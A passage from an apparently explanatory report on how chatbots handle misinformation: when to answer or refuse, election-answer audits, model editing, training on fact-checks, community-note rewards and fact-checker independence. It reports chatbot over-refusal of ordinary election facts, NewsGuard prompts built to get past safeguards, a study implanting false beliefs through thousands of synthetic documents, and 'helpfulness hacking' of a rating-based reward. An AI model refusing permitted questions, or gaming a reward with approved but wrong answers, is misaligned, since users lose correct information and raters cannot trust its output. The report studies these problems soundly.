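| Answer with stated uncertainty | "There was probably no second attack, but reports are still coming in." | A cautiously worded community note |
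| Rejecting the false premise | "There was no second attack. PolitiFact checked the rumour and rated it False." | A label with a verdict of False |

When a question contains a false premise, rejecting the premise helps the user most, but the model needs accurate information to do that. When NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, all of them pointed out the mistake.

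Demotion has no close equivalent in a chatbot, because a demoted post still reaches some people, while a chatbot gives one answer to one person. Removing a false post from a platform reduces the supply of the falsehood, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss a rumour leaves it wherever the user found it and withholds a possible correction. But a chatbot's false answer comes from the developer's own product, whereas a platform only hosts its users' false posts, so the developer has more reason to have the model decline when it may be wrong.

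### How sure the model should be

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer and c the cost of a wrong one. If refusing is worth nothing either way, the model should answer when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p·b > (1 − p)·c

Adding p·c to both sides gives p·(b + c) > c, so the model should answer when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose two friends ask a model when a bridge was built, to settle an argument. If a right answer is worth 2 and a wrong one is worth -1, the confidence threshold for answering is 1/3, and the model can offer its best guess as long as it says it is guessing. For a question about a polling place, a right answer might save the voter a few minutes, worth 1, while a wrong one might keep them from voting, worth perhaps -19. The threshold is then 19/20. These values are judgments, and they vary with the situation.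 A voter sent to the wrong building in the morning can still go to the right one, but ten minutes before closing they may not have time.

Chatbots were close to that threshold before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe tests of seven AI products in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. If only the potentially misleading answers count as wrong, p averaged about 0.94. But the products differed greatly, with ChatGPT's answers to voting questions wrong or outdated one time in ten and Claude's one time in three. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly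 used developer access, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The researchers replied that they had compared those answers with Claude's web version and found them similar.

Outside information, such as official election data or a fact-checker's verdict on a rumour, can raise a model's probability of being correct, p, above the threshold for answering. Democracy Works, an American organisation, compiles polling locations and deadlines with state and local election officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that these data were available directly in ChatGPT, and Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's AI products. If such data raised p from 0.90 to 0.99, the expected value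 of answering the polling-place question would rise from −1.0 (0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 19) to +0.8.

A flag that only marks a claim as "disputed" can't do this, because it doesn't contain a better answer. If the developer treats the flag as a reason for doubt, it can only lower p. A flag from someone who disputes only false claims would be more informative, but it would amount to a verdict of False.

The rule also requires a reasonable estimate of p for each question. Developers can estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and checking whether its answers agree, but a model can give the same outdated answer every time. Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes both inconsistent answers and old information presented as current.

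### What happened when chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard's audits provide some history of refusals, although the company has the same commercial interest here as in its election audit. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each of ten false claims in its 2025 audit: a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

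The best-known comparison, between August 2024 and August 2025, comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), which reports that false answers rose from 18% to 35% while non-answers fell from 31% to zero. *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) confirms the 31% and adds that chatbots debunked the false claim 51% of the time. Two NewsGuard reports from the months between, *September 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), help interpret the change. The last column of the table shows correct answers as a share of all the answers chatbots gave.

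| Audit | False | No answer | Correct | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 74% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 77% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 79% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

From August 2024 to August 2025, accuracy among answered questions fell from 74% to 65%, but the share of all questions that chatbots answered correctly rose from 51% to 65%. Which year was better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer has benefit b, a wrong answer does harm c, and declining counts as zero, the average value per question was 0.51b − 0.18c in 2024 and 0.65b − 0.35c in 2025. The 2025 value is higher only if c is less than about 0.82b. The 2025 chatbots were therefore more useful for settling a friendly argument about a bridge, where a mistake does little harm, but the 2024 chatbots were safer for questions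 where a mistake does serious harm.

NewsGuard describes the change as a "structural tradeoff" in which chatbots gave up caution for responsiveness. The other two audits give reason to doubt this. Between August and September 2024, non-answers fell by about 11 points, but false answers did not increase. Between July and August 2025, false answers rose by 15 points, and losing the last 5 points of non-answers could account for only a third of that rise. Ten claims are a small sample, so a few difficult ones can change a month's result considerably. In NewsGuard's later *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, better than in August 2025 but worse than in July 2025.

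The audits also don't represent ordinary users. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported during the 2024 election campaign that around 70% of the falsehoods chatbots repeated came in response to prompts written as if by bad actors. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate" counts every refusal as a failure, but refusing may be the best response to someone who wants help spreading a falsehood.

### Election questions in 2024 and 2026

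Google's Gemini was an extreme example of refusal before the British general election of July 2024. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots on 100 questions with verifiable answers. Gemini answered only ten, so it must have declined at least 35 of the 45 questions about basic facts, such as the date of the election. It usually suggested Google Search instead. ChatGPT was fully correct 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%.

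Even if every answer that was not fully correct counts as wrong, Perplexity's answers were better than refusing every question unless a wrong answer did almost five times as much harm as a right one did good (0.83 ÷ 0.17). At most seven of Gemini's ten answers were fully correct, so its answers were not limited to questions it could handle well. Ten answers is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect from a filter that blocks a subject without estimating p.

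*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had all become more willing to answer questions about the American midterms. But on the same day, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that Gemini was restricting answers about candidates and the electoral calendar in Brazil. In US tests that Innovating for the Public Good commissioned, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

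Chatbots continued to refuse some questions about whom to vote for. The threshold doesn't apply to these questions, because they have no right answer whose probability a developer could estimate. Chatbots should decline them because a company should not steer votes. Bot Mutiny describes an NPR test in which five chatbots all declined at first, but after a few more prompts all except Gemini listed candidates who matched the stated preferences of liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought this response and did not reflect normal use. That may be true, but a refusal that a few more prompts can overcome mainly affects users who don't ask again.

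### Where people go after a refusal

The threshold assumes that refusing is worth nothing, but someone who gets no answer may look elsewhere. Suppose the other source is right with probability q, and the user would rely on it just as much. A right answer then helps the user equally whichever source it comes from, and a wrong one does equal harm, so the model should answer whenever its own probability of being right, p, is greater than q. A chatbot that is right about polling places 90% of the time falls below the threshold of 0.95. It should send the voter to an official website that is right 99% of the time, but it should answer if the voter would otherwise rely on a neighbourhood Facebook group that is right 70% of the time.

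When a model declines to answer, the source users turn to instead is sometimes worse and sometimes better. Chatbots beat ordinary search results in NPR's propaganda test, so refusing would have sent users to a poorer source on average. AI summaries did worse than the ordinary results, though. After NPR told Microsoft about its failures, Bing stopped producing summaries for those queries, which was probably an improvement by this test.

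People who search carefully may lose little when a chatbot refuses. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in Britain researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups learned about the same amount, and the chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time. But the participants had agreed to do research, and Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office.

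A refusal does much less harm if it includes a link to a good source. Chatbots could do this more often. States United studied nearly 1,000 answers to election questions in six states and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of answers and Google's AI did so in 55.6%.

### Settled facts and dispute flags

Caution can also make a settled fact seem doubtful. In late October 2026, Google's AI Mode told American users who had won the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, but referred those who asked about 2020 to official results. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) describes screenshots of these responses. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports getting a direct answer from the Gemini app the same day. Referring users to official results for every election would have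 been harmless, but because AI Mode named the other winners, the referral for 2020 suggested that Joe Biden's victory was uncertain.

Google said that AI Mode checks election answers against news coverage or historical records and that there was "a technical gap with 2020". Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, found the problem fixed by that evening. Molloy guesses that the software referred users elsewhere when it could not complete the check, but points out that outsiders can't verify this. If the guess is right, a precaution that makes sense for a close race blocked an answer that was almost certainly correct.

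The Google case doesn't appear to have involved outside pressure, but if a system accepts dispute flags, people could use them to produce the same result deliberately. Suppose a model is 97% sure of a polling place, which is odds of about 32 to 1, and the developer halves the odds whenever someone flags an answer as disputed. One flag lowers the odds to 16 to 1 and p to 0.94, which is below the threshold of 0.95, so the model stops answering. The person who submitted the flag didn't have to provide evidence or another address. The same flag wouldn't stop the model from answering the question about the bridge's age, where p would have to fall below 1/3. The answers that are easiest to suppress this way are therefore the ones with the highest stakes.

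Laprevotte's simulations showed that a single account can also block some community notes. But when a note is blocked, others can still see the post and correct it, whereas they can't see a model's refusal in a private conversation.

Developers can reduce the risk by treating a flag as a request to check the claim and letting the model keep answering unless the check finds a problem. They could also require flaggers to give evidence and propose a correct answer. That would exclude some honest people who suspect an error but can't prove it, so developers could still review their flags without letting them change answers directly. Persistent objections alone should not count as evidence. In a 2024 test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found that Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", although several official reviews had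 upheld the result.

### A temporary hold for breaking news

The case for declining is strongest in the first hours of an emergency, when p is low but likely to rise soon. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's many false answers to a surge of breaking news, including the start of a war between Israel and Iran. Reliable information was often scarce or arrived later than the falsehoods. Chatbots debunked 60% of the false claims in June and 75% in July, according to NewsGuard (2025).

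During a hold, the model would withhold its verdict on specific unconfirmed claims about an event and link to the police, the emergency services or reporters at the scene. This could have stopped chatbots from repeating the false accusation against James Talarico a day after the video appeared. But a hold would also suppress correct answers when people most want them, and anyone using the model to debunk a rumour would have to wait.

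A model can still give safety advice while its verdict on the video is on hold. Wrongly telling the driver that the bridge is clear of flooding could be fatal, while wrongly telling them to avoid it means a detour. If a right answer earns 1 point and these errors lose 99 points and 1 point respectively, the model needs to be 99% sure before it calls the bridge safe but only 50% sure before it recommends another route.

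Each hold should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, unless someone at the company renews it and publishes the reason. Otherwise a precaution meant for one chaotic day could become a permanent ban on a subject, and people who want a claim to stay unresolved would have a reason to prolong the confusion.

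## Corrections used as training data

A temporary hold or an updated search index doesn't change the model, so it may repeat the old error whenever it answers without searching. A correction successfully trained into the weights affects every conversation, but it reaches users slowly and is hard to withdraw.

### Four ways to change the model

Developers can add fact-checks to the pretraining text, the huge collection from which a new model first learns to predict words. Before release, they have to gather the articles, filter out duplicates and poor pages, train the model, train it further on sample answers and test it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the end of GPT-4.1 mini's knowledge at June 2024 and tests a version from April 2025. A fact-check from May 2024 would therefore have taken about eleven months to reach users, and one from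 July 2024 would have missed that model.

A single article would also do little to correct a rumour that thousands of pages repeat. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour the more frequent claim.

Fine-tuning is faster. The developer continues training a finished model on a small set of examples, such as the question "Can nicotine cure Parkinson's disease?" paired with an answer based on a fact-check. Staff or another model write many versions of each pair. After training, the developer checks that other answers have not got worse and releases the new version, perhaps within days or weeks. Developers usually train a model to predict only the answers, but Slocum and colleagues found that models learned new facts better when they were also trained to predict the questions.

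Direct editing changes one stored fact. Software finds the part of the network that most affects how the model completes a sentence such as "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", calculates new weights that produce a different name, and writes them into the model. The calculation may take minutes, but a careful developer would spend longer on testing.

The remaining method uses human ratings as a reward. The model writes many answers, people (or software that predicts their opinions) score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. This changes how the model researches and writes rather than inserting a particular fact. It probably takes weeks or months, depending on whether the ratings already exist.

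### One new prime minister

Researchers developed direct editing to avoid the cost of retraining. Early tests suggested that it worked almost perfectly, but they mostly checked whether a model could state the edited fact. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested models on the consequences of an edit, using the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak as an example.

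If a developer edits only that fact, the model should name Sunak as prime minister. It should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, while still naming Carrie Johnson as Boris Johnson's wife. The developer didn't edit the facts about either marriage, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it already had.

Edited models rarely answered questions that depended on their new facts indirectly. After the editing method MEMIT was applied to the model GPT-J, the model reproduced 96.2% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on those facts through a chain of two to four steps. Before the edits, when the old answers were still correct, it had answered 40.5% correctly.

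*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit's ripple effect as all the other facts a model must add, change or delete to stay consistent. *SUIT* (2025) reports how MEMIT and two newer methods scored on that paper's test, with 100 edits about well-known subjects. The questions in this table use the prime minister as an example for three parts of the test, but the percentages cover all 100 edits.

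| Question after the edit | What the model has to do | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister of Britain? | Recognise another name for the country | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Who is married to the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Add a fact about the new prime minister | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Who is prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands? | Reach the country through another fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

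Even the edited fact often fails to appear in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that a Llama model had answered incorrectly. The methods fixed 38.5% of the errors on average, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. The earlier tests made the task too easy by supplying part of the correct answer and ignoring anything the model added after it. For example, if the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the test supplied "Horacio" and then checked whether the model produced "Coppola".

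When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another, the success rate fell to about 10%. Meta's European partners supply about 20,000 articles a month, so a developer who edited a model once for each article would reach 1,000 edits in a day and a half.

Fine-tuning on bare facts does not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues wrote 500 questions from facts that were current in September 2025, such as where the British prime minister's spouse was born. They then supplied the facts each model lacked by methods including fine-tuning and adding them to the prompt. Qwen-3 8B answered 26.8% of the questions correctly without the missing facts, 28.4% after fine-tuning on them, and 91.6% with them in its prompt. GPT-4.1 mini improved from 49.8% to 93.7% with the facts in its prompt. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model hardly improved with either method, so some models fail to use a correction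 even when it is in the prompt.

These models were all fairly small, and larger ones may do better. But the older studies support the same conclusion. Zhong et al. and Cohen et al. both got their best results by leaving the weights unchanged and supplying the new fact with the question. When a new person takes office, a developer should rely on retrieval.

### How firmly a trained-in fact holds

Fine-tuning works much better when the training text surrounds a fact with context. Slocum and colleagues had a model write documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated a claim as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 false claims, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

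The researchers tested whether the false claims affected tasks that did not mention them, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually acted on the false claim, except when it was absurd. Direct editing misses this kind of consequence. The variety of the documents seems to explain the difference, because training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well for direct questions but much worse for indirect ones.

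Most of the trained-in claims also held up when challenged. Telling the models that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles made only a slight difference. When a second model argued against each claim over four turns, the trained models often defended it. Longer reasoning did not correct the claims either. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

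Models abandoned claims that appeared only in the prompt much more easily. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow this gap by training models to accept whatever facts the prompt lists. These models held to the facts better than models without this training, but still abandoned them when repeatedly challenged.

A persistent user may therefore find it easier to argue a chatbot out of a correction it has just looked up than out of one it learned in training. These experiments probably exaggerate the difference, because they used false claims, and a model that abandoned one was returning to what it had learned before. Other training data would usually support a true correction.

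Instilling a claim this firmly requires a lot of text. Models generally adopted the false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so a developer would have to turn each fact-check into thousands of synthetic documents. At the study's prices, 40,000 documents cost between $16 and $80. Generating that many for each of 20,000 fact-checks a month would cost at least $320,000 a month and produce about 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. A large developer could afford that, but any mistake in the original article would be repeated throughout the synthetic documents. The researchers also did not test thousands of facts at once.

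A fact-checker's reputation may matter little when corrections are used as training data. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, the results hardly changed. Consistency between documents and clear statements of the claim mattered much more.

Training on one subject can also make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. One model was trained on the false claim that the drug Relyvrio had done well in trials and won unanimous approval in the United States. When researchers asked it how regulators evaluate drugs for rare diseases, it offered Relyvrio as an example. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a special tag reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A model trained on many debunkings of an accusation against a politician might similarly mention the accusation to people who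 had never heard it.

### Learning the claim from its denial

A fact-check has to repeat the claim it rejects, so training on it might teach the claim instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that this can happen with direct editing. In one example, they edited models with the statement that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux "is not English", then had the models complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The models tended to answer "English".

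Models also failed the reverse test. When edited to say that Darrieux's language was English, they still completed "is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed such negation tests on all four sets of facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing mainly links the name "Darrieux" to the word "English", while the words in between have little influence. If so, editing a model to say that there was no second attack in New Orleans could strengthen the link between the city and a second attack.

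The edited models also did much worse when asked whether a statement was true or false than when asked to complete it. This is a serious weakness for fact-checking because users often ask chatbots whether something they have read is true.

Ordinary training may have a milder form of this fault, or none. A model that learns from a whole article has to predict every word, including "not" and "false", and the surrounding paragraphs explain why the claim is wrong. But some risk remains, for example when software cuts a long article into pieces and leaves the quoted claim in one and the verdict in another.

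One precaution is to state what is true as well as what is false. For example, a fact-check could add "this clip shows the flood of 2021" to "this clip does not show today's flood", so that the model can also learn the correct date. A developer could check whether the precaution is necessary by training one copy of a model on the original fact-checks and another on versions rewritten this way. If the first copy repeated more of the false claims than a copy trained on neither set, the model would be learning the claims from their denials.

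### Ratings from both camps as a reward

Ratings of community notes offer another kind of training data. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using them to train AI note writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. The method would work as follows:

1. The model researches a post and drafts notes.
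2. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate each draft.
3. Software enters the predicted ratings into the bridging formula and calculates i_n, the helpfulness that viewpoint cannot explain.
4. Training makes the first model more likely to write notes like those with a high i_n.

AI developers already train models on human preferences, but they often rely on a small group of people to choose the better of two answers. If those people share a political slant, the model can learn it. The proposed reward gives a low score to a draft that appeals to only one political side. The model could learn to cite sources that both sides accept and to leave out needless provocation, without needing volunteers' time for every draft.

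The proposal would also use raters' written criticism. An explanation of what a note got wrong contains far more information than a rating of "not helpful". De and colleagues found some support for using such criticism when they studied notes that Grok revised after suggestions from volunteers. Helpfulness scores rose most when a suggestion challenged the previous draft's main claim, especially if it came from an active contributor. But the analysis covered only 285 revisions, and higher scores do not prove that the notes became more accurate.

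The main danger is that the model learns to write what both camps like instead of what is true, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". Take the two camps from the earlier example, with μ still at 0.3. If their average ratings of a note are a and b, then

i_n = (a + b) / 2 − 0.3

If one camp rates an accurate but irritating note 0.9 and the other rates it 0.4, its i_n is 0.35. Both camps might give 0.75 to a smoothly written note with a wrong date that neither notices, so its i_n would be 0.45 and it would get a higher reward than the accurate note.

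When a volunteer writes an inaccurate note that raters approve, the damage may end with that note. If a model writes one and is trained with the ratings as its reward, it would become more likely to write similar notes. The good accuracy of past notes is not much reassurance, because most of the people who wrote them were presumably trying to be accurate, whereas the reward favours accuracy only to the extent that raters notice errors.

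Fact-checkers could help by auditing a sample of notes. The developer could use the audits to estimate the probability e that a draft contains a factual error, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = i_n − 0.5e

If e is 0.05 for the accurate note and 0.6 for the false one, their rewards become 0.325 and 0.15, so training now favours the accurate note. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgment. The remedy fails if the auditors miss the same errors as the raters, so they would need to check original sources instead of judging whether a note sounds right.

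Li and colleagues also worry that the model would settle into a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest an additional reward for novel notes. That might make notes more varied but would not make them more accurate.

X already uses a related method. Miller and colleagues report that one of the two versions of Grok that draft notes for the company's Community Writer was trained further based on what people had previously found helpful. They do not say whether its reward follows the 2025 proposal. In June 2026, 29% of volunteers' ratings of the program's notes were for notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for the best human writers. The evaluation measures approval, speed and coverage but not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the program has begun to gain approval through errors that raters tend to miss.

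### When AI notes train the next AI writer

AI programs now write more than half of the notes X shows, so a new model trained on recent successful notes would learn largely from other models' writing. The same happens when developers train a model on synthetic documents, which another model has written.

Part of this loop works without retraining. Before submitting a draft, the Community Writer compares it with 100 of its recent successes and 100 of its recent failures, and discards it if it repeats a known mistake. This is sensible, but if volunteers miss an error, a false note can end up among the successes.

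Post selection can also create a feedback loop. The model that selects posts for the Community Writer learns from which earlier posts received a published note, whether a person or an AI program wrote the note. If AI programs write few notes on a subject and people do not fill the gap, few posts about it will receive notes. The model may then predict that similar posts are not worth attempting, so the gap will persist.

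People still rate every note, and their objections can correct much of what the AI programs get wrong. Errors that raters miss are the most likely to accumulate. X can limit this by recording which model wrote each note, giving human-written notes more weight in training, and testing new models on posts that no AI program has written about.

Other developers may not be free to use the same material. Miller and colleagues mention that X prohibits using its programming interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model. Fact-checkers can restrict their archives too, as Snopes has done with most AI chatbots. A developer that makes an agreement with a fact-checker, instead of copying its pages, can also require it to report any verdict that later changes.

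### When a verdict changes

Suppose again that the fact-checker has to reverse its verdict on the bridge clip and corrects the web page within minutes, and that 100 people a day ask a model about the clip. If the model looks up the verdict through an index that picks up the change within a day, about 100 people get the outdated answer. If the verdict is in the model's weights and the developer needs ten months to replace the model, about 30,000 people get the outdated answer.

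The developer has several ways to act sooner, but none is as simple as amending a page. Editing the model directly is unreliable. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents with the new verdict might work, but training was attractive because it fixes a verdict firmly, which would make the old one harder to replace. The developer could also supply the new verdict through retrieval. The results of Feng and colleagues suggest that some models would use it, though they tested ordinary outdated knowledge rather than deliberately trained facts.

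Removing the training may be easier if the developer planned for it. Slocum and colleagues put each false claim into an adapter, a relatively small set of additional weights that a developer can detach from the main model. Detaching the adapter would remove the mistaken verdict and every other correction in it. The developer would need a record of which fact-checks went into which adapter, and would have to train the other corrections back in.

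Training therefore suits errors that are old, stable and often repeated. The claim that nicotine cures neurological disorders is a good candidate if the medical evidence remains clear, because people may ask about it for years and it will keep appearing online. Training also suits bad habits, such as describing a picture that the model cannot open or inventing the name of the street where an attack happened, because the right response does not depend on the latest news.

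Training a model on fact-check verdicts is a poor choice for claims about office-holders, polling places, events still in progress and old footage that may be reposted with a new caption. Even for stable claims, developers could wait a year before adding a verdict to the training data. The delay would do little harm as long as the model could look up the fact-check in the meantime, and it would give others time to find any mistake in the verdict.

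## Keeping editorial independence when corrections feed a model

A fact-checker's verdict that enters a chatbot's search index or training data can reach far more people than a label on one post, so more people have a reason to influence it. Fact-checkers lose their editorial independence when someone with an interest in the outcome gains control of a decision that should depend on the evidence, which is often called capture. The five such decisions are which claims to check, what verdict to give, what consequences the verdict has, whom to pay, and how to settle appeals.

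An AI company that wants to protect a senator whose vote it needs could press its fact-checkers to rate the senator's statement Missing Context instead of False, which would require them to be dishonest. It could also protect the senator without any dishonesty from the fact-checkers, by putting senators' statements outside their scope, accepting a rating of False but instructing its model not to mention the rating, letting their contract lapse, or having its own staff uphold the senator's appeal.

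The table shows who makes each decision in Meta's two systems, and who might make it if fact-checkers supplied corrections to an AI developer.

| Decision | Meta's fact-checking program | Meta's community notes | Possible arrangement with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims to check | Fact-checkers, within limits that Meta sets | Contributors | Fact-checkers, using the developer's data on common questions |
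| What verdict to give | Fact-checkers | Contributors, through a formula that Meta chooses | Fact-checkers |
| What follows | Meta | Meta, which adds a label but no penalty | The developer, under published rules |
| Whom to pay | Meta | Nobody is paid | A fund with several donors |
| How to settle appeals | The fact-checker that gave the rating | No formal appeal, though a post's author can ask contributors to review a note | An outside panel |

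### Scope and money in Meta's program

Meta's most important limit on what fact-checkers could rate was its exemption for politicians. They could rate an ordinary user's false post about an election, but not a candidate's. One argument for the exemption is that a company that labels candidates' statements could sway a vote. But the exemption also protected the people with the most power over Meta. Community notes are more independent in this respect, because contributors may write notes on politicians' posts and on opinions, according to the Oversight Board's March 2026 advisory opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

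Ending the American program was also Meta's decision alone, and the ten organisations that lost their contracts had nowhere to appeal. Indicator points out that Zuckerberg offered no evidence when he accused fact-checkers of political bias. In 2021, Meta had reported that 63% of surveyed users who had seen its warning screens thought it applied them fairly, according to Catalanello and Sanders. They also report that when a journalist asked Donald Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's threats to send him to prison, Trump said, "Probably, yeah," though his guess doesn't establish Zuckerberg's motive.

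Meta's renewed contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States, often at lower pay, run out at the end of December 2026. Fact-checkers who publicly object to Meta's plans are therefore criticising a customer that will soon decide whether to renew. They don't necessarily soften their verdicts as a result, and their networks have criticised Meta openly. But lower pay reduces the number of claims they can check, even if they judge every claim honestly.

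Having a second large funder may not help much. Full Fact says that Google stopped funding it in the months after Trump's re-election. Google also stopped supporting two funds for fact-checking and media projects, to which it had given about £38 million since 2013. In September 2025, Google's parent company told the chair of the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube "has not and will not empower fact-checkers" to label content. If two technology companies each provide 30% of a fact-checker's income and both withdraw under the same political pressure, the fact-checker loses as much as if a single company providing 60% had withdrawn.

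### Volunteers under pressure

Volunteers have no contract to lose, but they can be pressured in other ways. The Oversight Board examined those pressures after Meta asked which countries to leave out when it expands community notes beyond the United States.

Coordinated groups are one danger. The Board cites research on X in which dishonest raters, making up between 5% and 20% of all raters, could suppress notes that others found helpful. Such a group has two weeks to remove a note before its status becomes fixed. Meta told the Board that it had detected no coordinated manipulation so far. However, Full Fact cites an Indicator investigation which found that five X users had worked together during the 2024 British election campaign to remove notes from accounts linked to the Conservative Party.

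In repressive states, volunteers may face danger for taking part. Contributors' names do not appear on notes, and Meta says it keeps contributor accounts separate from user profiles. But a government might demand the data or infer who wrote a note. The Board therefore wants Meta to leave these countries out until it has tested its protections against simulated attacks and adopted a clear policy on police requests. The Board also recognises that leaving them out has a drawback, because anonymous notes might be one of the few ways to challenge an official claim in a country without free media.

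The bridging formula creates a problem for minorities. An expert told the Board that the scale on which the formula places raters might reflect a disagreement about memes or a football star instead of the country's main political conflict. Even if the scale captures the main conflict, two majority groups may share a prejudice against a minority.

Suppose 100 people rate a false note about a minority, and μ in the earlier formula is 0.3. Of these raters, 95 come equally from two opposing majority camps, and each camp gives the note an average of 0.8. The other five belong to the minority, sit in the middle of the scale and rate the note 0. The overall average is 0.76 and doesn't tilt towards either camp, so i_n is 0.46, above X's threshold of 0.40. X would show the note even though every rater from the minority had rejected it.

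The Board has only limited evidence that this happens, from a group of South Asian organisations that studied notes on X in India, but it concludes that the risk is plausible enough for Meta to assess before expanding. Experts told the Board that a formula could use several scales at once, which would help only if enough members of the minority took part.

Meta also influences which posts volunteers see. It told the Board that its software makes posts less prominent in the contributors' feed when it predicts they will break Meta's rules. Meta does this to expose fewer people to harmful material, but the Board points out that the posts most in need of context may get fewer notes as a result.

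When the Board wrote its opinion, users could not appeal a note, even if it was inaccurate or distorted what they meant. Meta was then exploring a way for them to request more ratings. A post's author can now ask other contributors to review a note.

In a comment to the Board, Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis argued that writing and rating notes is unpaid "data labor" that benefits platforms. They warned that the burden could fall disproportionately on journalists, experts and marginalised communities. The term fits X, which now trains its AI note writer partly on volunteers' ratings. Working unpaid protects volunteers from financial pressure, but they have no obligation to take on difficult claims, and many lose interest. Research cited by the Board found that the share of note authors who remain active on X is shrinking.

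The Oversight Board's position shows how hard it is to make an outside body independent. Meta chose the question the Board would answer, and the Board made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers. Meta gave the Board only summary figures, in confidence. The Board's advisory opinion is not binding, and Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* mentions reports that Meta has considered ending the Board's funding by 2028.

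Supporters of fact-checking can overstate the Board's findings too. The EFCSN (2026), the European fact-checkers' network, said the Board had called on Meta to adopt a hybrid of notes and professional fact-checking. In its opinion, the Board speaks favourably of combining the two and says the presence of fact-checkers should affect where Meta introduces notes, but it does not recommend that Meta keep its fact-checking program. Many of the network's members have a financial interest in that program.

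### The American government and NewsGuard

NewsGuard's dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, shows how a government can pressure a supplier without disputing any particular verdict. NewsGuard scores news sites on nine published criteria and sells the scores to readers, AI companies and advertisers. Advertisers use the scores to avoid certain sites, so a low score can cost a site money.

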